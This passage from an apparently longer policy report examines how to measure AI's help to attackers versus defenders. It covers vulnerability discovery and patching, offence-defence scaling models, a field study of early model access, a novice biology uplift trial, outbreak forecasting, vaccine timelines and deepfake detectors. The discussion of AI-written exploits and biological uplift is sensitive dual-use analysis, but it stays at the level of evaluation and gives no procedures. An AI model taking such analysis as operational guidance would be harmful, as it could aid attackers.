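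This favours whoever searches first. If both sides double their machines and the defender starts earlier, the defender finds and fixes the next bug, and the attacker has to double again to find another. But an attacker who doubles their machines also halves the time needed to find a bug that the defender already knows about and users haven't yet patched. More computing power on both sides therefore helps defenders who patch quickly and hurts those who patch slowly.

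The rule applies to a given fuzzer, and a new method may find different bugs with little effort. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate of discovery as a power law that falls with time, where a larger exponent α means a faster fall. In experiments, α was 2 to 4 for simple fuzzers and about 0.4 for the crowd in a bug bounty programme. Between the first month and the tenth, the rate would fall by a factor of at least 100 for the fuzzers but only about 2.5 for the crowd, probably because people bring different skills and ideas. If AI models behave like the crowd, both defenders and attackers will keep finding flaws with them for years. If they behave like simple fuzzers, defenders who run them early could find most of the flaws the models are able to find.

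### How far the precedent applies to AI

The best reason for optimism is that defenders can run these tools continuously, before they release their software. Rescorla's argument doesn't apply to a bug that developers catch within hours, because no user has to install a patch and *C*ₚᵤᵦ is zero. He acknowledged that fixing flaws without disclosing them would change his calculation. Attackers also can't search code they can't see. AI models could check every change to a program too, though Kilian and Ingram say that continuously scanning large codebases with frontier models is too expensive for most projects.

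For flaws in software that people already use, AI weakens the precedent set by earlier tools. SATAN reported known problems, a fuzzer produces a crash, and Metasploit's users relied on others to write exploits. A frontier model can both find a new flaw and write the exploit. It can also turn a released patch into an exploit within hours, as Mythos Preview reportedly did. Rescorla warned in 2004 that faster development of attacks from patches would increase *C*ₚᵤᵦ and make disclosure less attractive, but argued that automatic patching would have the opposite effect.

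AI also requires less expertise than a fuzzer. Someone using a fuzzer has to write a harness and work out whether a crash is exploitable, which used to keep many amateurs out. Claude Code solved RAND's hacking challenges from simple instructions. Small software projects without a security specialist also benefit, but they still have to judge what the model reports.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) estimates the cost of that judgement, using an earlier Claude campaign on Firefox that led to 22 accepted vulnerabilities. There were about 5.1 reports for each accepted vulnerability. If the campaign cost $5,000 to $20,000 to run, finding each accepted vulnerability cost $227 to $909. Checking the reports would have added $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability, assuming each report took half an hour to two hours of expert time. The paper treats discovery and exploitation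 as separate economic problems, and its figures exclude the cost of writing exploits and reviewing patches. The figures suggest that a cheaper model would lower only part of a defender's costs.

Tuncdogan expects AI to follow the same course as Metasploit, with a dangerous period while some organisations are exposed, followed by one in which both sides use the tools and compete on whatever AI can't yet do. This is plausible, but the earlier tools are a poor guide to how long the dangerous period will last. An administrator who ran SATAN could look up the fix for each problem in its tutorial, while most of the flaws that AI models have found in open-source software still have no fix.

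## Should equal gains in attack and defence count equally?

Suppose tests show that a model doubles the share of attacks that get into a network and halves the share of break-ins that defenders miss. Multiplying the two ratios, as in the earlier example of a test network, gives no change in the number of damaging break-ins. This calculation assumes that attackers try as often as before, that both gains carry over equally from the test to real networks, and that the defenders who improve are the ones under attack.

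The idea of an offence-defence balance comes from the study of war. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann compared the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If AI made each dollar spent on attack or defence more productive by the same factor, the ratio of these costs would seem to stay the same.

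### Failed attempts and slow repairs

Attackers can use unreliable tools sooner than defenders can. Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that an attacker whose exploit fails can usually adjust it and try again, while a defender's false alarm can interrupt a service and a single missed intrusion can be disastrous. If only one in five AI-written exploits works, an attacker can run all five, but a defender with five AI-written patches, four of them right, still has to find the wrong one before installing it. Attackers do take some risk when they fail, since a noisy attempt may expose them.

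Some measurements already include the extra work defenders must do to check their patches. If a trial times defenders until they have a checked, working patch, its result includes the checking time, so reducing the defenders' measured gain to account for checking would count it twice. A benchmark that accepts any patch that passes its tests leaves out this extra work.

Defenders also do more work that AI can't easily speed up. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of experts by the US scientific academies, explains that AI can let attackers scout targets, find vulnerabilities and deceive staff in fewer steps. Validating alerts, coordinating a response and installing patches are harder to speed up, because they involve several teams and a mistake can disrupt the organisation.

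The same speedup on automated steps can help attackers more than defenders if a model can do more of the attackers' work. In an invented example, an attack and a repair each take 20 days of work. A model does 18 days' worth of the attack and 8 days' worth of the repair ten times as fast as people, who do the rest at their old speed. The attack now takes 3.8 days and the repair 12.8, so attackers are 5.3 times as fast as before and defenders 1.6 times. A benchmark of the automated steps would show the same tenfold gain for both.

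Potter and colleagues found a similar gap in the research. None of the 183 papers and reports or 34 benchmarks they reviewed covered using AI to deploy fixes. This is weak evidence about what companies do, because they rarely publish how they roll out patches. The review also only covers work up to August 2025, before companies reported patching thousands of their own vulnerabilities with AI tools.

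How well a fix spreads depends on the field. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research does more to prevent misuse than to enable it. They argued that this depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway. They concluded that disclosing software vulnerabilities often favours defence, but cautioned against assuming the same of other research. Software is a favourable case because a developer can write one patch and copy it to every user at almost no cost. A vaccine against a newly described pathogen may take months or years to develop, and then every person needs a dose.

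### Organisations that adopt slowly

Better defences may not reach the people under attack. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that most discussion of the balance between attack and defence focuses on large technology companies, which watch for new threats and can pay to counter them. They call the rest "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. They cite a UK government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had trained any staff in security during the previous year.

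Neglecting security may have been a reasonable gamble for these businesses, because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. In an invented example, attacking a small firm takes $5,000 of skilled work and has a 10% chance of yielding $20,000. The expected return is $2,000, which is less than the attack costs. An AI model then cuts that cost to $1,000. If the firm adopts an AI defence that cuts the chance of success by the same factor, to 2%, the expected return falls to $400 and the attack still doesn't pay. If the firm does nothing, the attacker spends $1,000 for an expected return of $2,000.

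Equal gains therefore do cancel for a firm that adopts the defence, but a firm that doesn't may face attackers for the first time. Across the economy, if attackers' success rate doubles everywhere and only a share *s* of organisations halve their missed break-ins, damage changes by a factor of

2 × (1 − *s*/2) = 2 − *s*.

The gains cancel only if everyone adopts the defence. If only the 32% of UK businesses with a two-week patching policy adopted it, damage would rise by 68%, assuming attackers hit all businesses equally. Attackers would probably move towards the unprotected businesses, which would increase the damage further.

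Murphy and Stone make an argument but do not measure attacks on these firms. They also acknowledge that small firms get some protection indirectly, because a firm that uses Google's infrastructure or Apple's devices benefits from those companies' security teams. The effective rate of adoption is probably well above the rate found in surveys of small firms.

### When both sides search harder

Equal gains in attack and defence don't always cancel out, even if every defender adopts AI immediately. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models how each side's chance of winning changes as both invest more. In simple models of ground invasions and of attacks through undiscovered vulnerabilities, growing investment by both sides favoured attack when investment was low and defence when it was high.

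Murphy and Stone give two reasons for this in software. An attacker can use any flaw the defender hasn't fixed, and when both sides have searched only a little, the defender has probably not found the flaw the attacker found. But a system contains a finite number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough can find nearly all of them.

A program with ten flaws shows how this works. Each pass over the code finds any given flaw with a probability of 10%, independently of other passes. The defender makes *k* passes and patches everything found, then the attacker makes *k* passes. Either side finds a given flaw with probability *p* = 1 − 0.9ᵏ, so the attacker holds an unpatched one with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance of holding at least one of the ten is

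1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *p*)]¹⁰.

The last column of the table assumes that each patch has a 10% chance of never reaching the machine under attack.

| Passes by each side | Chance of finding a given flaw | Attacker's chance, all patches installed | Attacker's chance, 90% installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 61% | 61% |
| 2 | 19% | 81% | 82% |
| 5 | 41% | 94% | 95% |
| 10 | 65% | 92% | 96% |
| 20 | 88% | 68% | 87% |
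| 40 | 99% | 14% | 69% |
| 80 | over 99.9% | 0.2% | 65% |

A model that doubles both sides' searching from one pass to two raises the attacker's chance of success from 61% to 81%. Doubling from 20 passes to 40 cuts it from 68% to 14%. The attacker's chance stops rising and starts falling when each side finds half the flaws. We can't tell from a test showing that both sides search twice as well whether the software is above or below that point.

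In the last column, the attacker's chance never falls below about 65%, however hard defenders search, because on average one of the ten patches is missing. Real installation rates are often below 90%. Murphy and Stone add that real systems keep changing, and that new code brings flaws nobody has searched for. Garfinkel and Dafoe's defensive phase is therefore a real possibility for software that developers check before release and update automatically, but it may never arrive for an old system that nobody maintains.

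### What experts expect

Potter and colleagues also surveyed researchers and practitioners in AI and security. They emailed colleagues and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 129 people who opened it, 34 finished, and no question had more than 46 answers. In one question, respondents rated who would benefit more from frontier AI over three periods, on a scale from 0 (only attackers) through 50 (parity) to 100 (only defenders). The intervals below are approximate and assume 46 answers. They would be wider with fewer.

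| Period | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 34.2 | 25.3 | 27 to 42 |
| 5 years | 43.6 | 21.2 | 37 to 50 |
| 10 years | 49.8 | 26.0 | 42 to 58 |

The respondents expected attackers to benefit more over two years, though about 29% of them expected defenders to. The ten-year mean is almost exactly at parity, but the standard deviation of 26 means that many of the experts expected a large advantage for one side or the other, and their answers averaged out.

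Respondents saw the same gap in current tools, rating AI's effectiveness on a five-point scale at 3.2 for attacking computer systems and 2.7 for defending them. They also expected AI to carry out attacks by itself sooner than defences. Their most common explanation for the attackers' advantage was that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close them all. Those who expected the gap to narrow pointed to defenders' larger budgets, their access to more data and the chance of getting new models early.

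The survey is useful mainly for the reasons respondents gave. Its sample was small and came from the researchers' own contacts, and the answers predate the models of 2026. The scale also measures who benefits more, not whether harm will rise, so a score of 34 does not translate into a discount.

### The case for defenders

An attacker needs only one way in, but once inside must avoid notice at every step, while the defender needs to notice only once. If an intrusion takes five steps and defenders have an independent 20% chance of detecting each one, they catch 67% of intruders. If AI raises that chance to 40%, they catch 92%. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that detection will increasingly favour defenders, after a period of opportunity for attackers.

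Defenders also know and control the systems they protect. They have the source code and the logs, and they can close a connection, add a decoy or replace a weak component, while an attacker has to work with whatever is there. For flaws that developers fix before release, attackers' chances are those in the first column of the table, not the last. Defenders can also share fixes, so one company's patch to a common library protects everyone who installs it. An attacker who shares an exploit makes it more likely that someone will notice and fix the flaw. A single defensive find that protects thousands of organisations may therefore deserve more credit than a single offensive one.

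The British government's technical bodies take this view seriously. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. The work's stated aim is to help organisations "retain a defender advantage", which implies that they already have one. The National Academies expect attackers to gain first, but think continuous AI-driven defence, with better testing and system design, could eventually favour defenders if investment and coordination continue.

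Project Glasswing has provided some field evidence on how much a head start helps defenders. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview, including Microsoft, Google and Cisco, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic bars from its models. The organisations with access disclosed about 120% more vulnerabilities than if their disclosures had followed the Chinese firms' trend. A comparison with 26 large firms outside China, over a shorter period, found a smaller and less certain increase of about 40%.

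The extra work didn't visibly slow repairs. Vendors with access fixed flaws reported through an independent programme about as quickly as before, and Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass on fixes. This weakens the argument that repair must be a bottleneck, at least at rich companies. But Mosk could observe only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed, and Anthropic's partners had found thousands more.

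Some of the benefit may also have reached firms without access. Mosk found that outside researchers who had worked only on the 13 organisations' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it once Glasswing began, compared with researchers who had never worked on it. Part of that fall may continue an earlier trend. The first group's reports on other companies' software rose to roughly 2.5 times the level otherwise expected.

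The effect on attacks is much less clear. Attackers exploited a smaller share of the 13 organisations' disclosed vulnerabilities within a month, a fall of about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But the number they exploited did not measurably change. Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's disclosed vulnerabilities within three months. The share fell because defenders disclosed many more flaws that nobody was attacking. According to Mosk's abstract, AI helped defenders fix flaws "before attackers exploited them", but the counts don't show that attackers would have found those flaws.

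The estimates also don't show that the work was useless. They are too imprecise to exclude a moderate fall in attacks, and attackers had probably developed many of the exploits they used in mid-2026 before the launch. Attackers also had no access to Mythos Preview, so this was a test of giving the model to defenders alone. The result is still a reason not to credit defenders with one prevented attack for every extra flaw they fix.

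### Discount or delay

It is right to discount a measured defensive gain when part of it never reaches the people at risk. If the whole gain reaches them, but later than the attackers' gain arrives, the right adjustment is to count it in full from that later date.

If models keep improving, a delay in defenders' gains can matter as much as a reduction in them. Suppose each new model doubles attackers' success at once and halves defenders' misses a year later. After a single model, damage doubles for a year and then returns to its old level. If a new model arrives every year, defenders are always one model behind and damage stays doubled. If one arrives every six months, they are two models behind and damage stays at four times its old level. The National Academies' comparison with the early internet suggests that such gaps can last. Companies connected their computers much faster than they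 secured them, and better practices, regulation and insurance came only after major incidents.

| Reason for unequal credit | Adjustment to defensive uplift | Data that would set its size |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders have to check the model's work | Discount, unless the trial already counts the checking | Hours of checking and remaining errors per usable result |
| Testing and installing fixes takes time | Delay | Days until installation, compared with days until the first attack |
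| Some systems never get the fix | Discount | Share of exposed systems still vulnerable after a year |
| Some organisations don't adopt the tool | Discount that shrinks as adoption spreads | Use of the tool among organisations that attackers target |
| Both sides search harder | Discount or premium | New flaws found per extra search, and how often both sides find the same ones |
| Developers fix flaws before release | Premium | Share of flaws caught before release, with and without the model |

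The installation figures would probably matter most, because they determine whether it ever starts to favour defenders when both sides search harder. Researchers can collect some of them without the companies' help by scanning the internet for machines that still run vulnerable versions. They would need to repeat the scans for months after each patch and report large and small organisations separately, since an average weighted towards Google's servers would be a poor guide to a small firm's servers.

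## How can AI's help to biodefence be measured?

In software, researchers can count patches and scan the internet for machines that lack them, but biodefence has no comparable unit because the people who do it produce very different things. Health agencies try to notice outbreaks early, laboratories identify the pathogen and sometimes trace its source, doctors diagnose patients, and researchers design vaccines, antibodies and drugs.

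| Task | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing an outbreak | Days of earlier warning, at an agreed number of false alarms | Reports from clinics and laboratories |
| Identifying a pathogen | Share of contaminated samples detected, at a fixed false-alarm rate | Software that matches samples to known genomes |
| Tracing its source | How often the method names the right source, and how often a wrong one | Existing forensic methods |
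| Diagnosing patients | Share of infected patients diagnosed correctly, and how soon | Existing tests and doctors' judgement |
| Designing a vaccine, antibody or drug | Share of designs that work in the laboratory, and days until people can use the product | Designs by specialists without the model |

Several of these measures have two parts because either part alone is easy to achieve. The research review *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Infectious Diseases* cites a system in Lombardy, Italy, that used ambulance-service records to identify places where COVID-19 was spreading, with a sensitivity (recall) of about 80%. That figure alone doesn't show how useful the system was, because a system that flagged every town every day would have a sensitivity of 100%.

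### Noticing an outbreak

The best evidence comes from systems that ran in real time, since researchers who test a model on past outbreaks can end up tuning it to data they have already seen. In *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks*, Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues (2026) combined Google search trends with official health data to try to predict when each of the 50 US states would see a sharp rise in flu-like illness and in hospital admissions for flu and the lung infection RSV.

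The system ran live from August 2024 through the following winter. It detected 98.0% of outbreak onsets, about five weeks ahead on average, and more than 82% of its alarms were correct. Data from past seasons alone leaves 10 to 20 weeks of uncertainty about timing, and the system narrowed this to two to six weeks. That would help a hospital plan its winter staffing.

The result is much weaker evidence about new diseases. Flu comes back every year, so the system had many earlier outbreaks to learn from and many to detect. If each state had one onset for each of the three conditions, there were 150 onsets, and the system detected 147 of them with up to about 32 false alarms. If a similar system watched for new pathogens, raised 32 false alarms a year, and detected the one real outbreak, only 3% of its alarms would be right.

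Once an outbreak has started, health agencies also want to know how many people will need a hospital bed. In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly write, test and improve forecasting programs. They combined the programs' forecasts for flu, COVID-19 and RSV during the 2025–26 US season. The combined forecasts consistently matched or beat the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ensembles, which pool forecasts from many expert teams.

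This comes closer to measuring uplift than most cybersecurity benchmarks, because the baseline is the best forecast health agencies already had. Google Research (2026) reports that its forecasts also ranked at or near the top of public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. Nicholas Reich, who runs those leaderboards, is a consultant to the project and co-wrote the paper. This conflict of interest matters less because teams submit their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

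The leaderboards use the weighted interval score, which penalises forecasts for being vague as well as for being wrong. If a forecaster gives a 90% interval from *l* to *u*, the penalty is

(*u* − *l*) + 20 × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval).

If 210 people are admitted, a forecast of 100 to 200 admissions scores 300 (100 + 20 × 10) and a forecast of 80 to 220 scores 140. Lower scores are better. The full score is a weighted average of the scores for several such intervals and the error of the central estimate.

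Rankings can change a lot from one season to the next. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes an AI model that came 24th of 27 in the CDC's flu contest in 2023–24 and first of 36 a year later. That first place was by absolute score, and the model came only 11th by a relative version of the same score. Martinson and colleagues' result covers one season, so it needs repeating.

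Early warnings and forecasts save lives only if people act on them, and averages can hide the outbreaks that matter most. ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026) reports a World Health Organization official's claim that "epidemic intelligence" has cut detection time in Africa from seven days to two. Epidemic intelligence includes people and reporting networks as well as software, so AI does not account for the whole five-day reduction. In the same year, Ebola caused by the rare Bundibugyo virus probably spread in the Democratic Republic of Congo for several weeks before the authorities recognised it, according to The Standard's *Ebola may have been spreading in DRC weeks before it was detected* (2026).

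### Identifying the pathogen and diagnosing patients

Laboratories can look for unknown pathogens with metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as one taken from wastewater, instead of testing for one organism. Standard software then compares the fragments with known genomes. *Contrastive Deep Learning for Variant Detection in Wastewater Genomic Sequencing* (2025) points out that this comparison can miss variants that differ greatly from those genomes.

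AI models may help by learning general patterns in the sequences. *METAGENE-1* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on more than 1.5 trillion base pairs (the "letters" of DNA and RNA) from wastewater, and proposes adapting it to detect human pathogens. A health agency can't judge from the size of the training set how early the model would detect a pathogen.

To measure how well a model detects new pathogens, testers need to know its sensitivity at a fixed, very low false-alarm rate. In an invented example, a sample yields a billion fragments, of which 100 come from a new pathogen. A model that recognises 90% of those and wrongly flags one in a million harmless fragments raises 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Analysts could still find the pathogen by checking which flagged fragments fit together or become more common each week. A test should therefore score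 the whole process, from sample to public warning, and not just how well the model classifies fragments.

Tracing a pathogen to its source needs a stricter limit on errors, because a false match could lead one country to accuse another. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for US investment in AI for this work. A fair test would include samples from sources the model had never seen, for which the right answer is "unknown".

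A model can predict the total number of cases accurately while misdiagnosing individual patients. *Integrated Deep Learning Surveillance of Unknown Pathogens with Pandemic Potential* describes a model that reads the text of chest-scan reports to find pneumonia of unknown cause, which can be the first sign of a new disease. In a simulation, the number of cases it predicted correlated strongly with the actual number (0.90). The researchers caution that this doesn't show the model can give early warning. It also doesn't show that the model diagnoses patients accurately, since a model that missed ten real cases and wrongly flagged ten others would still get the total right.

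Early Ebola is hard to diagnose because it can look like malaria. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026) also describes a "critical detection gap" involving GeneXpert, a common testing machine. An AI assistant might lead a doctor to suspect Ebola sooner, though it can't replace a missing test. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some clinics to use an assistant, then comparing them with the other clinics on the number of days from a patient's first visit to a confirmed diagnosis and the number of patients isolated unnecessarily.

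### From a design to a usable vaccine

A computer can predict whether a designed antibody will bind to a virus. Laboratory tests can confirm the binding, but an antibody can bind without stopping infection. For vaccines, the next steps are to test safety and immune response in volunteers, then test protection in people exposed to the disease, and then approve, manufacture and deliver the vaccine.

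An AI-designed vaccine has passed the first of these human tests. *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working* (Cara, 2026) reports that scientists at the University of Cambridge used AI to design pEVAC-PS, a vaccine against several coronaviruses. In healthy volunteers, it appeared safe and produced an immune response to more than one coronavirus. The trial didn't test whether the vaccine prevents disease, and without a conventionally designed vaccine to compare it with, nobody can tell how much the AI contributed.

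The Bundibugyo outbreak gives an idea of how long the remaining steps take. No vaccine against the virus existed in May 2026. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, aims to have safe, effective and accessible products within 100 days of a pandemic threat, a goal it calls the 100 Days Mission (*100 days into the BDBV response*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Congo declared the outbreak |
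|---|---|---|
| 15 May | Congo declares the outbreak | 0 |
| About 1 June | CEPI funds three vaccine candidates | 17 |
| 24 July | First volunteer receives the University of Oxford's candidate | 70 |
| 25 August | Day 100 of the international emergency, with two candidates in early safety trials | 102 |
| Late October | Efficacy trial begins in Congo with Ervebo, an existing Ebola vaccine | About 165 |
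| 30 November | Oxford's candidate joins the efficacy trial | 199 |

Scientific American reports that CEPI's funding came just over two weeks after the outbreak was announced, and Techno-Science's *Un premier vaccin contre l’Ebola Bundibugyo entre en essai chez l’humain* (2026) gives the date of the first injection. allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026) reports over 12,100 confirmed cases and nearly 6,000 deaths by 30 November.

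Faster design could have saved at most 17 of the 199 days before the efficacy trial, because CEPI had chosen its candidates by about day 17. Ervebo needed no design, because regulators had already approved it against a related virus, but its trial still took more than five months to start.

The trial also adds to the delay. Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo* quotes a WHO director who expected the first results to take several months. CEPI's *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* warns that faster design doesn't help if factories, trials and regulators aren't ready. CEPI was also short of $128 million. Confirmed cases rose by about 480 a week on average between 11 August and 30 November, so such delays are harmful.

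AI could still save time elsewhere, for example in planning trials or analysing their data. In *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, Buntz (2026) reports that CEPI is applying GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-sciences model, to the 100 Days Mission and this outbreak. To measure the effect, CEPI would have to record how long each step took with the model and how long similar steps took without it.

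AI might also help more before an outbreak than during one. CEPI's *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission* explains that the 100-day goal depends on a head start, including a library of vaccines for each virus family. If Oxford's candidate had completed its safety trial before May, developers could have avoided part of the 129 days between the first volunteer and the efficacy trial. A useful long-term measure would therefore be the number of virus families with a vaccine candidate that has already passed safety testing.

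### The trial of novices

Biodefence has no equivalent of the large randomised trial that has been run in a real laboratory on the offensive side. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model part of the process of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off.

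Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759).

This result doesn't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without. They calculated that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with the models being a serious hindrance or a large help.

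The partial results suggest the models may have helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). After seeing the results, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They caution against using the trial as a worst-case estimate, partly because both models and users are improving.

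### The missing trial of defenders

Nobody appears to have published a matching trial in which public-health or laboratory staff did defensive work with and without a model. The closest is a study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). It looked at situations that mirror both legitimate and illegitimate use. Hong and colleagues class it among hands-on studies that had ten or fewer participants, were short, or both.

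Hong and colleagues' trial contains a little evidence about defence. Vaccine laboratories also grow cells, so a gain on the trial's cell-growing task, if real, would help a new laboratory assistant as well as an attacker. But most defenders are not novices. As Hong and colleagues point out, an expert can spot a model's mistakes and knows what to ask, which could make the uplift larger. Experts also have less to learn, so the uplift could instead be smaller.

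*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests and laboratory trials. It also argues that well-resourced groups may gain less from AI in relative terms, but that a small gain matters more in their hands. The paper makes this second point about states that might cause harm, but the point would apply equally to a national health agency.

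A defensive trial could give teams of epidemiologists the same simulated health records, hide outbreaks in some of them, and let half the teams use a model. The main results would be days to detection and false alarms. If detection times vary between teams with a standard deviation of three days (an invented figure), finding an improvement of one day would take

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² / 1² ≈ 141 teams per group.

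Few countries have that many, so each team would need to work through several simulated outbreaks. Such a trial would be easier to approve than a trial of help to attackers, because nobody would have to handle anything dangerous or learn a risky skill.

### Tests of laboratory knowledge

Without such trials, developers rely on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks models to solve practical problems in virology experiments, and the experts who wrote it left out explicitly hazardous material. Reflection used it to assess Beam but excluded 172 of the 279 questions because they require images. The company treats the score as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge", not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

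The same VCT score could also indicate a defensive benefit, because vaccine researchers have failed experiments too. Capture-the-flag scores are ambiguous in the same way, but the people likely to benefit are different. Hong and colleagues suggest that questions written by experts in technical language may overstate how much a model helps novices. If so, a high VCT score is better evidence of help to trained virologists, most of whom do legitimate research. That somewhat favours the defensive interpretation, although a single trained attacker could do enormous harm.

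*The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that such tests are much cheaper and more repeatable than laboratory trials and can rule out abilities. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, because a model that can't solve these problems offers little help of this kind to anyone, while a model that can solve them may or may not help either side. The tests also don't cover regulators, factories or trial sites, which accounted for much of the wait for a Bundibugyo vaccine.

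### Who is proposing defensive evaluations

OpenAI has made the most explicit commitment to measuring AI's help to biodefence. Its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026) states that evaluation "must cover both sides of the ledger", meaning misuse risk and better defensive outcomes. It promises shared benchmarks, pilots with experts and measurements of real-world impact, but reports no results.

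Some of the groups using GPT-Rosalind do work that would be fairly easy to score. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* names two, Fourth Eon and SecureDNA, that use it to screen DNA orders. They could report what share of dangerous orders they catch when they hold a fixed share of harmless orders for review. Exame's *OpenAI anuncia programa de biodefesa para organizações que utilizem sua IA* (2026) describes SecureBio's detection project as looking for new outbreaks in wastewater and nasal swabs. That project could report how many days earlier it detects them.

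The US Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense recommends investing in AI for surveillance, diagnostics and countermeasures, but defines uplift as an increase in a person's ability to cause biological harm. By that definition, a model that halved the time needed to detect an outbreak would provide no uplift.

IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026) is more immediately useful, though it was not intended as an evaluation of AI. It is one of a series of updates that vaccine funders and their partners issue every 15 days on the progress of tests, treatments and vaccines. If organisations keep such records for every outbreak, researchers will have a baseline for judging whether AI shortens any of the steps. They will need records from several outbreaks, because viruses, funding and security differ so much from one to the next.

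## How can AI's help against fraud and synthetic media be measured?

Fraud looks easier to measure than biodefence because victims lose a countable sum of money, but AI can help prevent that loss at several points. Suppose a criminal clones a woman's voice from her online videos, phones her father and asks him to send £2,000 at once. Software might recognise the voice as synthetic, the father's phone might warn him that the conversation resembles a scam, and his bank might hold the payment or recover the money.

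Detecting synthetic media, warning people about scams and preventing bank fraud need different measures. For a detector of synthetic media, testers need to know the share of fakes it catches and the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. For a scam warning, they need to know how many people stop because of it and how many innocent calls or payments it interrupts. For a bank, they need to know how much money it saves, minus the cost of delaying honest customers. Success at one of these jobs doesn't guarantee success at the next. Even a perfect detector of synthetic voices can't help against a scammer who uses their own voice, and the person being scammed may ignore a correct warning.

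### Detectors outside the laboratory

Researchers usually evaluate detectors of deepfakes (media that AI has created or altered) by their AUC. This is the probability that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen fake than to a randomly chosen genuine item, so guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

Many detectors once had nearly perfect scores on academic datasets. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024. The averages below are calculated from the paper's results for three open-source detectors for each type of media.

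| | Average AUC on original test data | Average AUC on 2024 media | Best commercial accuracy on 2024 media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 93% | 55% | 78% |
| Audio | almost 100% | 51% | 89% |
| Images | 97% | 54% | 82% |

The paper reports that detectors' scores fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, though its table implies a fall of about 41% for video. Guessing would score 50%, so a fall of this size leaves a detector almost useless.

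The commercial audio score is probably too high, because when the labellers couldn't trace a recording's source, they called it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. Chandra and colleagues also say that human analysts would be at least 90% accurate, but they inferred this from how often their labellers agreed and did not test it.

Part of the gap between open-source and commercial tools came from tuning. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that adjusting the settings of one simple image detector raised its accuracy on the same benchmark from 63% to 81%.

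### New generators and human judges

Detectors trained on old fakes still do badly on new ones. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent video models to generate 2,420 five-second clips of people speaking in public. They tested nine detectors, all trained on a 2019 dataset, on these clips. One detector's AUC fell from 94.3% on an earlier benchmark to 49.8% on the new clips, and the best detector reached 69.7%.

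Retraining can greatly improve a detector, but its effects are unpredictable. When the researchers retrained the best detector on clips from a single open-source generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, its AUC on Grok Imagine rose from 66.5% to 96.8%, although it had not been trained on any Grok clips. Its score on Kling 3.0 fell slightly. Retraining it on clips from a different generator, LTX 2.3, lowered its average score.

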